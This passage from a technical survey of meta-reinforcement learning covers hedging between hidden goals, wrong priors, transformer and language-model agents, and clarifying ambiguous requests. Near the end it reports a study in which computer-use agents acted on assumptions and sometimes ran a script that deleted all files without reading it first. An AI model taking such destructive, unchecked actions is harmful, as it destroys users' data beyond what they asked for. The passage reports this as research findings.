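where $w_j$ is higher if movement $j$ is likely to have the best outcome and to take the least effort. In their experiment, people started later and aimed between the targets when both were about equally likely. When one was likelier, they started sooner and aimed closer to it. An optimal planner would also aim closer to the likelier target. The more distinctive finding is that late starts went together with intermediate aims whatever the probabilities were, which Enachescu and colleagues attribute to competition between the two plans.

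Wong and Haith found that reaction time explained 1% or less of the variation in where people aimed. If the middle path were a weighted sum of two sideways reaches, people would also have gripped firmly, but Nashed and colleagues did not observe this. On balance, this evidence suggests that people plan the middle path as a single movement.

### How a network can end up in the middle by accident

Neural networks can average too, and some training methods make this the expected result. Suppose a network learns by copying experts who know the goal, and training minimizes the squared difference between its movement and theirs. Its best output is then $\sum_g b(g)\,a_g$, where $a_g$ is the movement of the expert for goal $g$. If two goals are equally likely, and one expert heads 30° left and the other 30° right, the network goes straight ahead. A goal-conditioned policy that receives the average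 of two possible goal positions may do the same, because it acts as if the goal were in the middle.

When two equally likely goals are 10 units away, 30° to either side, an agent that will learn the correct one after 5 units of travel does best by going straight ahead until then. This path averages 11.2 units, compared with 11.8 for heading directly to one goal. If the agent can find out only by reaching a goal, it should go to one and then, if necessary, to the other, which averages 15 units. The averaging network goes straight ahead even in this second case and stops halfway between the goals, where the two experts' movements cancel out.

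Averaging can also arise when researchers analyze the results. If an agent commits to the left goal in half the episodes and to the right goal in the other half, its average path runs up the middle, although the agent never went there. An agent that draws a new goal from its belief at every step may hover between the goals for a long time without planning for later information. The reveal time $k$ does not affect behavior in any of these cases, but it does change where a hedging agent should go, so varying $k$ is a natural way to tell hedging and averaging apart.

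### The nearest tests in meta-trained agents

There seems to be no published experiment in which a meta-trained agent can position itself between possible goals, later learns the correct goal regardless of its actions, and is compared with a computed optimum. Such an experiment may exist under another name.

The latent goal cart of Kuo and colleagues comes closest, since it has a goal on either side and a known optimum. But the goal isn't announced at a set time, and the cart learns about it by leaving the middle. When both goals are equally likely, the average distance to the goal is also the same at every position between them, because $1-x$ and $1+x$ average to 1, so the middle earns no more than any other position between them.

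If the cart's speed is limited, starting from the middle has some value because the total penalty on a trip grows with the square of its length. Trips of 1 and 1 therefore have a lower average penalty than trips of 0.5 and 1.5. The optimal policy has to balance this advantage against learning the goal sooner, and a near-optimal return does not show whether the agent took the advantage into account.

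A small change would make the cart task a test of hedging. The experimenter would start the cart well to one side, withhold the reward signal until step $k$, and announce the goal at that step. If the goal is equally likely to be on either side, the best policy moves the cart to the middle and stops there. The stop is what indicates hedging, because an agent already given a goal on the far side would drive the cart through the middle without stopping.

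Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, rate an action by the probability, under the agent's belief, that the agent can avoid unsafe states forever afterwards. The same position may therefore be safe under one belief and unsafe under another. An agent that maximized this probability would hedge by favoring positions from which it could stay safe in any likely task.

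However, their experiments do not require that. A simulated half-cheetah must run in an unknown direction or at an unknown speed, but all tasks in a benchmark share the same speed limit, so what counts as safe does not depend on the unknown direction or speed. Their agent kept violations near zero. Its policy also receives a single sample from the learned belief at each step, so it is never given the belief's uncertainty.

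### An experiment that would test it

The experimenter makes the two direct roads on the junction map one-way, so an agent that has set out for A cannot turn back. The experimenter then varies the probability $p$ of the more likely goal, the step after which the agent learns the goal, and the number of steps $R$ that a wrong commitment adds. On the original map, $R$ is 4. Adding a 2-step link between the goals lowers it to 2, and adding a 4-step delay for leaving a wrong goal raises it to 8.

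The table gives the value of $p$ below which going to the junction takes fewer steps on average than committing to A. A dash means it never does.

| Agent learns the goal | $R=2$ | $R=4$ | $R=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | – | – | – |
| After step 2 or 3 | – | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| After step 4 | – | – | 0.83 |
| After step 5 | – | – | 0.67 |
| After step 6 or later, or never | – | – | – |

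(For news after step 4 or 5, the best hedge takes one step from the junction toward A just before the news comes.)

The agent sees $p$, $R$ and the reveal time at the start of each task, because without them even a Bayes-optimal agent could not know when to hedge. Training covers all combinations of the three. The map has about 14 positions, and the agent's belief can only be the original odds, certainty of A or certainty of B, so backward induction finds the exact optimum almost instantly.

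The main measure is how often the agent takes the road to the junction in each cell of the table, counted episode by episode because averaging the paths could be misleading. The baseline is an agent that is told the goal from the start. Total reward is a poor measure here because an agent that never hedges can lose very little. At $p=0.7$ and $R=4$, for example, it loses only 0.2 steps per task.

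Near the thresholds, chance may determine whether an agent learns to hedge or commit, as Lange and Sprekeler found for exploration in bandits. The experiment therefore needs many training runs and some settings far from any threshold. Comparing copies of the agent saved throughout training with the optimum, as Mikulik and colleagues did, would show whether agents first learn to commit and only later to hedge.

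A second version in an open plane would test for averaging, which can't happen in the same way when the agent chooses between separate roads. The two goals lie 30° to either side of straight ahead, and the agent learns which one is correct either halfway or never. A hedging agent goes straight ahead only when the answer comes halfway, while an averaging agent does so in both cases.

The experimenter could also borrow the force-field study's idea and give the agent a lever that must be up on the direct routes and down on the middle one. A blend of the two direct routes would leave the lever up. The agent could learn the down setting from some tasks with a known goal straight ahead.

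Hedging may well be easier to learn than probing. An agent that never reads the sign can't practice using it, but here the agent receives the announcement on every route. It can therefore learn what the announcement means before it has any reason to go to the junction. If agents learned to hedge on this map but still walked past the sign, that would suggest that lack of practice is the main obstacle to probing.

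## Goals that differ from those in training

In the proposed hedging experiment, the agent sees the odds of each goal at the start of every task. Ordinarily, it learns these odds from the goals it encounters during meta-training, so the training distribution becomes its prior, the belief with which it starts each new task. Even a perfectly trained agent is therefore optimal only for that distribution.

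An agent trained with A at probability 0.9 takes too long in the sign example if A and B are equally likely in the test. The table gives the average number of steps for this and three other changes, in both worked examples.

| Probability of A in training | Probability of A in the test | Sign example: agent | Sign example: best possible | Junction example: agent | Junction example: best possible |
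|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 6 | 4.8 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 11.2 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 4.4 |

In the third row, the best policy stays the same despite the changed odds, so the agent loses nothing. In the last row, the agent heads for the goal that is now unlikely.

### What an exact Bayesian would do

An agent that uses the training distribution as its prior and applies Bayes' rule without error can still do badly when the test goals differ from those in training. A trained network that does equally badly may therefore be making correct inferences from a prior that is wrong for the test.

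If only the probabilities of the goals change, evidence can correct the agent's prior. Suppose the agent can read a sign without a detour, the sign is right 90% of the time, and it shows B. An agent that started with even odds would now assign B a probability of 0.9. An agent that started with 0.9 on A would assign B only 0.5, and would need a second, independent sign showing B to reach 0.9.

In the original example, however, the agent never enters the alcove, so it sets out without any evidence. It also makes the same mistake in every test task, because the experimenter clears its memory between tasks. To learn the new odds, it would need to keep its memory across tasks and to have trained on sequences of tasks with different odds.

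New goals need not be a problem for an agent if they come from the range it trained on. If training goals can be anywhere on a semicircle, a test goal will almost always be at a new point, but the prior covers it. If the agent instead trains on the same 20 points repeatedly, an exact Bayesian would give the rest of the semicircle zero probability, and would find a goal there only if it happened to pass close by. A network that also searches the gaps between those points departs from the Bayes-optimal policy for its training set, and therefore does better when the test goals are in the gaps.

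Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a goal that the prior excludes, because zero times any likelihood is zero. If the prior includes only places A and B but the goal is at C, an exact Bayesian tries A and then B. After both fail, every product in Bayes' rule is zero. The rule then divides by their sum, which is also zero, so the new belief is undefined and the theory no longer favors any action. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, allow any belief at this point and mention the original prior as a possible default, which would send the agent back to A.

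### How much a wrong prior can cost

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, prove a limit on the damage. Let $f$ be the true distribution of tasks and $\hat f$ the one for which the agent's policy $\pi_{\hat f}$ is optimal. If $\mathcal L_f(\pi)$ is the average total cost of policy $\pi$ under $f$, then

$$\mathcal L_f(\pi_{\hat f})-\mathcal L_f(\pi_f)\;\le\;2\,C_{\max}\,T\,\lVert f-\hat f\rVert_1$$

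where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step, $T$ is the number of steps, and the last factor adds up the differences between the two distributions. The proof is short. Replacing $f$ with $\hat f$ changes the average cost of any policy by at most half the right-hand side. Under $\hat f$, the agent's policy is at least as good as $\pi_f$, so its disadvantage under $f$ can come only from making that replacement once for each policy.

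The bound can be very loose. In the first row of the table, the distributions differ by $0.4+0.4=0.8$. With a cost of 1 per step and at most 12 steps, the bound allows a loss of up to 19.2 steps, but the agent loses 2.

A small error in the prior can still change an agent's behavior a lot while barely changing its return. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.76 walks past the sign, while one that gives A 0.74 reads it. If the true probability is 0.74, guessing takes 6.08 steps on average, compared with 6 for reading the sign.

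For Thompson sampling in bandits, Simchowitz and colleagues bound the difference in total reward between using the right prior and a wrong one by $2H^2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. $H$ is the number of pulls, $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average payouts of two arms, and TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of differences used above. They prove that the square of $H$ is unavoidable in the worst case. The proof for Bayes-optimal policies avoids the square because such a policy is the best one for its own prior, which Thompson sampling generally is not.

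Over a long enough task, a Bayesian agent should recover from almost any prior that gives the truth some probability, a condition known as a "grain of truth". Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this helps little in short tasks. For example, a news site may recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves.

### Training on a limited number of goals

The training loop described earlier draws a new goal for every task. If the designer has a fixed collection of tasks instead, the agent's prior depends on how often each goal happens to appear in it. Suppose the true probability of A in the sign example is 0.6, so the agent should read the sign. In a collection of ten tasks, there is an 18% chance that one goal makes up more than three quarters of the tasks, and an agent trained to the optimum on that collection would skip the sign. With 100 tasks, the chance is below one in a thousand.

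Rimon and colleagues ask how many tasks are enough when the possible tasks form a continuum. Their method spreads a small bump of probability around each of the $n$ training tasks and finds the best policy for the resulting distribution. A goal between two training goals is then no longer excluded. With probability at least $1-1/n$, the loss compared with the Bayes-optimal policy is at most a constant times

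$$T\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters that describe a task, and $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how smoothly the true distribution varies. If $\alpha=1$ and we ignore the logarithm, halving the bound takes 8 times as many tasks when $d=1$ and about 4,000 times as many when $d=10$. If the tasks vary mainly along a few directions, a second theorem replaces $d$ in the exponent with the number of those directions and adds an error term for finding them. The theorems assume that we can compute the best policy for the estimated distribution, which is rarely possible.

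The practical version, VariBAD Dream, is a modification of VariBAD. It treats the encoder's output at the end of an episode as a description of the task. It then samples new descriptions near the known ones and uses the decoder to generate the rewards and movements of these "dream" tasks. The policy trains on real and dream tasks together.

VariBAD and VariBAD Dream were tested on 50 new goals on a semicircle, with 15 random seeds. With 10 training goals, both did badly. With 20 or 30, VariBAD Dream earned modestly more reward than ordinary VariBAD. With 40, ordinary VariBAD was already near-optimal. A rough calculation fits this pattern. If the semicircle has a radius of 1 and the reward extends 0.2 from the goal, about 27% of new goals are more than 0.2 away from all 10 training goals. That share falls to 8% with 20 training goals, 2% with 30 and under 1% with 40.

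Filling the gaps with dream tasks made by averaging the descriptions of real ones worked less well. Rimon and colleagues suggest that the shape of the task distribution may be responsible, because the goals lie on a semicircular arc and the average of two points on it falls inside the semicircle, where there are no goals.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds for tests in which the distribution itself changes and relates them to how far the agent falls short of the optimum. It also notes that, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, the agent's own behavior determines its training data. An agent that has stopped reading the sign therefore learns nothing more about it, no matter how many tasks the designer adds.

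*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) aims to improve the inference instead. Its agent, GLiBRL, learns a set of features and assumes that rewards and movements are linear in them, with unknown weights and noise. The agent can then compute its belief exactly with Bayes' rule, rather than approximate it as VariBAD does. It was trained on 10 or 45 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and tested on five others, adapting to them without changing its networks. In both settings it had the highest overall success rate of the methods compared, although MAML had a slightly better average rank per task after training on 10 tasks (2.25 against 2.50).

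The updates are exact only if the learned features also suit the new task. GLiBRL's policy receives the average weights under the belief but not their uncertainty, because including it made training unstable. GLiBRL's success on new tasks is therefore weak evidence that it explores in a Bayes-optimal way.

### Two predicted failures of VariBAD

In the VariBAD paper, Zintgraf and colleagues predicted two problems if test tasks came from a different distribution than the training tasks. The agent's inference would be wrong, because of its prior, its updates or both, and its policy would be unable to interpret the resulting belief. They expected that the encoder, decoder and policy might need more training, and suggested that large decoder errors could serve as a warning.

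*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tested agents on tasks that had zero probability in training. In the navigation task, the agent starts at the center of a circle and the goal is on the edge. The agent trained on goals in one quarter of the circle and then faced a goal in another. In the sparse version, it receives a reward only near the goal. Other tests changed a half-cheetah's target speed, replaced the target speed with the goal of running as far as possible in one direction, or swapped the half-cheetah for an ant and vice versa.

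In the table, a score of 0 means no better than an untrained network, and 1 means as good as a network trained from scratch on the test task. "Further training" means 2 to 10 million steps of gradient updates on that task. MAML always receives this training.

| Method | Navigation | Sparse navigation | New speed | Speed to direction | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
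| RL², weights frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², further training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, weights frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, further training | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With frozen weights, RL² and VariBAD mostly failed, and in ordinary navigation they did worse than untrained networks. This is consistent with the prediction but does not show which of the two problems was responsible, because further training updated every part of VariBAD at once. Retraining only the encoder and decoder would help to separate the two problems. If the agent still failed, the policy would be the likely cause.

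The failures also do not show that the agents had learned Bayesian inference badly. In ordinary navigation, the reward is the negative distance to the goal. If an agent trained on goals to the left takes a step left and the distance grows, no goal in its prior is consistent with this. In sparse navigation, a VariBAD agent trained on goals to the left followed a fixed path to the left when the goal was on the right. An exact Bayesian agent with the same prior would also search the left first, and would have no guidance after finding nothing there.

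Further training helped VariBAD partly by accident. Its encoder and its estimates of future reward kept changing as they adjusted to the new data, which made the agent move more randomly, and it sometimes ended up on the right side. MAML stayed in its old search area and never changed because it received no reward. Like the transfer test of Kuo and colleagues, this is retraining rather than adaptation within a task. In ordinary navigation, RL² and VariBAD usually had to train for longer than a new network would have.

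Hoppmann and Scholz cite results that seem to favor RL². On unfamiliar half-cheetah speeds, RL² scored about −150 almost from the beginning, while MAML never did better than −400. Hoppmann and Scholz could not tell from the published figures why the scores differed. These results are compatible with the finding of Xiong and colleagues, because they compared each method with a version of itself trained from scratch, and did so after MAML had trained for 2 million steps on the new speed.

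Someone has to decide when to start the further training. Leaving it on all the time slightly reduced performance on familiar tasks, so it would be useful if the agent could recognize an unfamiliar one.

### Training for caution

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) changed meta-training so that agents respond to risk and ambiguity, which a Bayes-optimal agent ignores. Risk is the spread of possible returns when their probabilities are known, and ambiguity means that the probabilities are unknown.

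To make an agent sensitive to risk, they let the training environment react to the agent's own value estimates. If action $a$ normally leads to outcome $o$ with probability $T(o\mid a)$, and the agent currently values that outcome at $\hat V(o)$, the environment uses

$$\rho(o\mid a)\propto T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta\hat V(o)}$$

With a negative $\beta$, bad outcomes happen more often in training than their true odds. For example, at $\beta=-1$, a bet whose true odds of winning or losing 1 are equal wins only 12% of the time in training, so the agent learns to value it at −0.76 and prefers a sure 0. For small $\beta$, the learned value is approximately the mean plus $\beta$ times the variance.

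The agents chose between two urns of ten marbles, where green marbles gave a reward of 1, red ones −1 and white ones 0. In the tests, one urn held only white marbles and the other held a mixture. Agents trained with $\beta=-1$ mostly chose the all-white urn, and agents trained with higher values of $\beta$ chose the mixture more often. Agents trained with $\beta=0$ were close to neutral.

To respond to ambiguity, an agent needed a way to detect unfamiliar situations. In the urn experiments, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained 20 separate agents on urns of red, green and white marbles. The agents' value estimates were similar for familiar urns but differed for urns with colors they had never seen. Another agent, the meta-policy, received only the average and spread of these estimates. It trained on urns that could also contain blue marbles, which were new to the 20 agents, so it learned what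 tends to follow when their estimates differ.

The test used yellow marbles, which no agent had seen. If the blue marbles had given a reward of −1, the meta-policy avoided urns with many yellow marbles, and if the reward had been 1 or more, it sought out those urns. The same pattern appeared in a gridworld with gray marbles, tested over 200 layouts. The cautious agent also collected slightly fewer of the good green marbles, because avoiding the gray ones made the green ones harder to collect.

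Hedging, as used here, differs from both kinds of caution. A hedging agent goes to the junction only if that takes the fewest steps on average, but a risk-averse agent may go there even at $p=0.8$, because the length of that route is certain.

An ambiguity-averse agent can also read the sign when a Bayes-optimal agent would guess. Suppose the probability of A is either 0.7 or 0.9, and the agent does not know which. A Bayes-optimal agent that considers both equally likely uses the average, 0.8, and guesses A, which takes 5.6 steps on average. One common rule for ambiguity-averse agents is to judge each action by its worst case. If the probability is 0.7, guessing A takes 6.4 steps on average, so an agent following this rule reads the sign, which takes 6.

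The meta-policy learns from the blue marbles whether unfamiliar things tend to be good or bad, without calculating worst cases. The same kind of training can therefore make an agent reckless if the unfamiliar things in it are usually good. The meta-policy also doesn't need to work out which position would keep several goals within reach, and an agent that avoids anything new may end up far from all of them.

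## Transformers and language models that adapt in context

Most of the agents discussed so far have a recurrent memory, which compresses everything the agent has seen into a fixed number of activations. A transformer instead keeps the observations, actions and rewards of the current task, in order, in its input, called the context, and can draw on any of them at every step. The agent otherwise adapts as before, with the context replacing the recurrent activations as its memory.

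The network can still lose earlier information, because its context has a maximum length. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, found that their agent needed a context of two to four episodes to adapt near-optimally to hidden goals in a small room. It began to adapt once the context was about one episode long, because a context of that length still holds most of the previous episode when a new one starts.

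How much a transformer helps depends on the task. On a ten-armed bandit, Laskin and colleagues found that RL² generally did no better with a transformer than with an LSTM. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's paper on its Adaptive Agent, reports a large benefit on 3D tasks with up to 300 steps per attempt. A plain recurrent network did not adapt on these tasks, but it reached most of the transformer's performance when given access to 64 of its past activations.

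Neither kind of memory settles whether an agent will probe or hedge. That depends on what the training asks the network to produce.

### Copying an agent that is still learning

Algorithm Distillation, the method of Laskin and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks, and save everything it does, from its first random steps until it has mastered the task.
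2. Cut out sequences that span several episodes.
3. Train a transformer to predict each action in a sequence from what came before it.

The source agent improves over the course of the record, so the transformer can predict the agent's actions well only if it also predicts that improvement. On a new task, the transformer takes the actions it predicts and improves from episode to episode. When the records came only from fully trained experts, the transformer usually failed to explore.

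In one test, the agent starts at the center of a dark 9 × 9 room and has 20 steps per episode to look for a hidden goal. The transformer eventually earned as much reward as RL², and it needed less experience to learn than the algorithm it had copied.

However, eventual return is weak evidence of how an agent searched. The 80 cells around the start divide into four blocks of 4 × 5 cells, and an agent can cover one block per episode. A planned search therefore finds any goal within four episodes, but Laskin and colleagues ran their test for 1,000. The source agents had no incentive to plan such a search, because each trained on a single goal and improved through gradual weight updates.

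For the same reason, the method should not produce probing or hedging. A source agent that practices goal A sees the same sign every time, gains nothing from it, and stops making the detour as it improves. A transformer that copies such agents would wander into the alcove about as often as a beginner does in early episodes, and not at all in later ones. It might use a sign it happened to see, since the sign helps predict where the source agent will go, but it would not seek one out. It would also avoid the junction, because a source agent learns nothing new from the announcement.

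The result is different when the source algorithm explores well. Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer to imitate UCB on bandits where the odd-numbered arms were usually the rewarding ones during training and the even-numbered arms were during the test. The transformer performed nearly as well as UCB after this change, but RL² did not. UCB has no prior about which arms are rewarding, whereas training encouraged RL² to learn one that was wrong for the test.

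### Copying an expert who knows the goal

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT. Each training example contains a record of interactions, possibly random, with one task, plus a state and the action that the best policy for that task would take there. The network learns to predict this action, and at test time the agent samples its actions from the predictions. This amounts to sampling a new goal at every step, as in the posterior sampler of Ortega and colleagues.

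For their main proof, Lee and colleagues change the training so that the agent keeps to one goal per episode. They also give the network a list of earlier states, each labeled with the best action for that goal. In the sign example, if the first label is a step toward A, the next one is too. During a test, the agent's own steps replace the labels, so after one step toward A, it keeps going that way. New rewards enter the record only when the episode ends.

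By the theorem, the agent's trajectories then have the same distribution as those of posterior sampling, provided that the network fits the training distribution exactly and that whoever collected the records did not know the goal. The experiments use the simpler version without the extra labels, which Lee and colleagues call a convenient approximation.

Like any posterior sampler, an ideal DPT doesn't act just to gain information or hedge between possible tasks. DPT nevertheless explored well in the tests. On five-armed bandits, it matched UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 pulls. In a 10 × 10 version of the dark room, Lee and colleagues trained it on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. Given records of random behavior with an average return of 1.1, it achieved a return of 61.5. When it had to collect its own experience, it ended with a higher return than RL². The difference must come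 from imperfect training or from the unfamiliar goals, because no policy can beat the one RL² is trained to approximate on the training distribution. The result therefore doesn't show that copying experts is the better objective.

DPT also generalized to the 20 new goals better than the theorem predicts. An exact posterior sampler would never deliberately head for these goals, because its prior excludes them, but DPT took a direct path to the goal whenever its record contained a visit there.

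The interpretation remains influential. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) explains the success of this kind of training as implicit posterior sampling. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026), Chen, Du and colleagues tested the interpretation on bandits, using two conditions that every posterior sampler meets.

The first condition is that the agent's choice probabilities should depend only on the relevant totals, so reordering the same pulls and rewards should not change them. The second is that these probabilities should stay the same on average when the agent simulates its own next observations. Suppose A has probability 0.6 and the agent is about to see a sign that is right 90% of the time. The sign shows A with probability 0.58, which raises the belief in A to 0.93. Otherwise, the belief falls to 0.14. Weighted by their probabilities, the two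 beliefs average 0.6. A posterior sampler picks A with a probability equal to its belief, so its probability of choosing A also averages 0.6.

DPT failed the first test in every setting. The second test requires reward predictions, which DPT doesn't make, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do, and these failed both tests. The agents failed even where their performance closely tracked Thompson sampling, and they still failed when made insensitive to order. The tests detect systematic differences, which can be small. A Bayes-optimal agent would also fail the second test, since before reading the sign it is certain to enter the alcove, and afterwards it is certain not to. Leaving ties aside, only failure on the first test counts against an agent being Bayes-optimal.

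### Training a large transformer on return

The Adaptive Agent is a scaled-up relative of RL². DeepMind trained it to maximize return, with one to six attempts per task, on a pool of 25 billion tasks in a simulated 3D world. The agent receives its goal as an input, but the rules may be hidden, such as which two objects turn into something else when they touch. The problem is still Bayes-adaptive, but the agent is uncertain about the transitions rather than the goal.

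With more attempts, the agent improved on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its score rose about as quickly across attempts as human players' scores did. In one of these tasks, the agent has to find out which objects to combine, and a wrong combination can lead to a dead end. It tried different pairs until it found the right one, then repeated the solution more efficiently.

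Nobody has computed the optimum for these tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* instead compares the agent with a copy that had further training on the test tasks. It also scores only the last attempt, so the results don't show whether the agent gave up too much reward in the earlier ones.

Training on return should produce an agent that reads the sign and goes to the junction whenever this saves steps on average. But instead of drawing training tasks at random, DeepMind used a curriculum that favored tasks where the agent still seemed to fall well short of the best result. This greatly improved performance, but it also changes the task distribution for which the agent becomes optimal. Suppose the goal is A with probability 0.9 and the agent always guesses A. It then does badly only when the goal is B, and a curriculum might repeat those tasks until they made up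 more than a quarter of the training. The agent would then learn to read the sign, even though always guessing A is faster on average at the true odds.

### Language models with several attempts

A pretrained language model can adapt to its context without having been trained on repeated attempts at hidden tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz note that large models increasingly show behavior that used to require special training, which makes it hard to tell whether they really meta-learn. Comparing three versions of the same model could show what meta-training adds: one that is only prompted, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, and one trained on its return over several attempts.

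In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Their method, LaMer, gives the model three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection that it can read during the next attempt. Success on the second attempt counts 0.6 times as much as success on the first, and success on the third counts 0.36 times as much. The model has to generate its own experience, unlike the language model that Rentschler and Roberts trained on random actions.

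The tasks are Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper, and Webshop, where the model looks for a suitable product in a simulated online store. The table gives success rates in percent on the first attempt and within three attempts.

| Version of the model | Sokoban, first | Sokoban, three | MineSweeper, first | MineSweeper, three | Webshop, first | Webshop, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
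| Prompted to reflect | 6.4 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Best ordinary RL | 41.6 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Two more attempts add about 3 points or less for the model trained with ordinary RL, and between 13 and 31 points for LaMer. LaMer does worse on the first attempt on MineSweeper and Webshop. It still scores higher on MineSweeper, about 60 compared with 54, when later successes are discounted as in LaMer's training.

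LaMer's first attempt may be weaker because LaMer trained on only a third as many first attempts, which is a simpler explanation than probing. For each update, the ordinary method sampled 24 separate attempts at a task, while LaMer sampled 8 series of up to three attempts.

The whole board is visible in Sokoban, so the model must be improving by correcting its own planning mistakes, not by discovering hidden information. In MineSweeper it can improve in both ways, because the mines stay in the same places between attempts.

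LaMer solved 80.5% of the MineSweeper boards within three attempts when its context held only its own reflections on earlier attempts, compared with 69.5% when it held only the full record of those attempts. The reflections contain nothing that was not in the record. They work somewhat like a sufficient statistic in words, and the model learns to write them through the reward it receives on the next attempt.

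Jiang and colleagues also trained on four kinds of household task in a text-based environment and tested on two other kinds in the same environment. LaMer succeeded in 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL, and in 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on games that were not part of the training. Their method, ORBIT, trains Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three attempts at each instance and one point per success. The test games are a maze, where the model sees only the neighboring cells, and Mastermind, where it has to guess a code. They describe a concurrent framework by Yan and colleagues (2026) as a discounted variant of their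 objective that was tested only in the environments it was trained in.

The table gives the success rate of the 8-billion-parameter model on the third attempt.

| Version of the model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary RL | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In the maze, ordinary RL on the same five games accounts for most of the improvement. After a failed first attempt, the prompted model visited 1.6 new cells on average, compared with 4.1 for the model trained with ordinary RL and 4.7 for the model trained with ORBIT. Mastermind provides much better evidence that training across attempts matters, because ordinary RL made the model slightly worse there, while ORBIT more than doubled its success rate.

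Mastermind is also a clear example of a hidden goal. The code is three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possibilities. The model has three guesses per attempt, and after each guess it learns how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but misplaced. The first guess leaves at most 36 codes, and the model has five more guesses before the third attempt, so a perfect player would always succeed by then. ORBIT, at 0.59, is still far from that.

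Lin and colleagues computed the optimal play in Mastermind by working through all guesses and answers, which is rare in research on language models. Their reference agent for the maze earns a bonus for entering new cells, so it searches well but is not Bayes-optimal.

Mastermind would allow a strict test of probing. A guess that earlier answers have ruled out cannot be correct, but it can still be useful if it separates the remaining codes better. A player who knew the code would never make such a guess. A confused model would also make impossible guesses, so the test would have to measure how much information they yield. Lin and colleagues report only success rates for this game.

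The 14-billion-parameter version of ORBIT matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on the two test games. Larger models improved mostly on later attempts. But when comparing model sizes, Lin and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its score on the test games, which inflates the results somewhat.

Unlike the reward in the sign example, the reward in ORBIT counts successes rather than steps. With three attempts of nine steps each, an agent that reads the sign always succeeds three times. An agent that guesses A succeeds $2+p$ times on average, since a wrong guess still reveals the goal for the later attempts. Reading the sign is therefore better whenever $p$ is below 1, even when it takes more steps on average.

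According to Jiang and colleagues, Qu and colleagues (2025) applied meta-training to single-turn math problems, where the model gets no feedback from an environment while it works.

### An unclear request as a hidden goal

A user who asks an assistant to "send the report to Sam" knows which Sam they mean, but the assistant may find two in the address book. The right recipient is then a hidden goal, and asking "Which Sam?" is a probe. The rule for the sign also applies here. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier Sam and $R$ is the penalty for choosing the wrong one, asking is worthwhile when the penalty for asking is less than $(1-p)R$.

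Suppose asking which Sam the user means takes half a minute of the user's time. If a report sent to the wrong person takes an hour to sort out, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. If the mistake takes only a minute to fix, it should pick the more likely Sam. The assistant can also hedge by leaving a draft that the user can send to either one, whereas it would send the report itself if it knew the recipient.

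The same conditions as before determine whether training produces such questions. If nobody answers during training, asking gives no information, like reading a blank sign, and the agent should learn not to ask. Demonstrations by people who knew what the user meant contain no questions to copy, just as DPT's labels never lead into the alcove. If a simulated user answers and asking carries no penalty, the agent should ask whenever it has any relevant doubt. To learn when a question is worthwhile, it needs training on requests with hidden intentions, with a user who answers and a penalty for asking.

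Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied what happens without such training. They gave 90 tasks to computer-use agents, which operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard. Thirty of the tasks leave out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies up a directory, but there are two scripts. Agents often chose by name and ran one that deleted all the files. They could have checked with little effort by reading the scripts first, without asking the user.

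On average across nine models, the agents set out to act on an assumption in 74.0% of these tasks and followed through in 42.6%. The first rate ranged from 56.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 90.0% for DeepSeek-R1. With thirty tasks, a single task changes a model's rate by more than 3 points, so small differences between models mean little.

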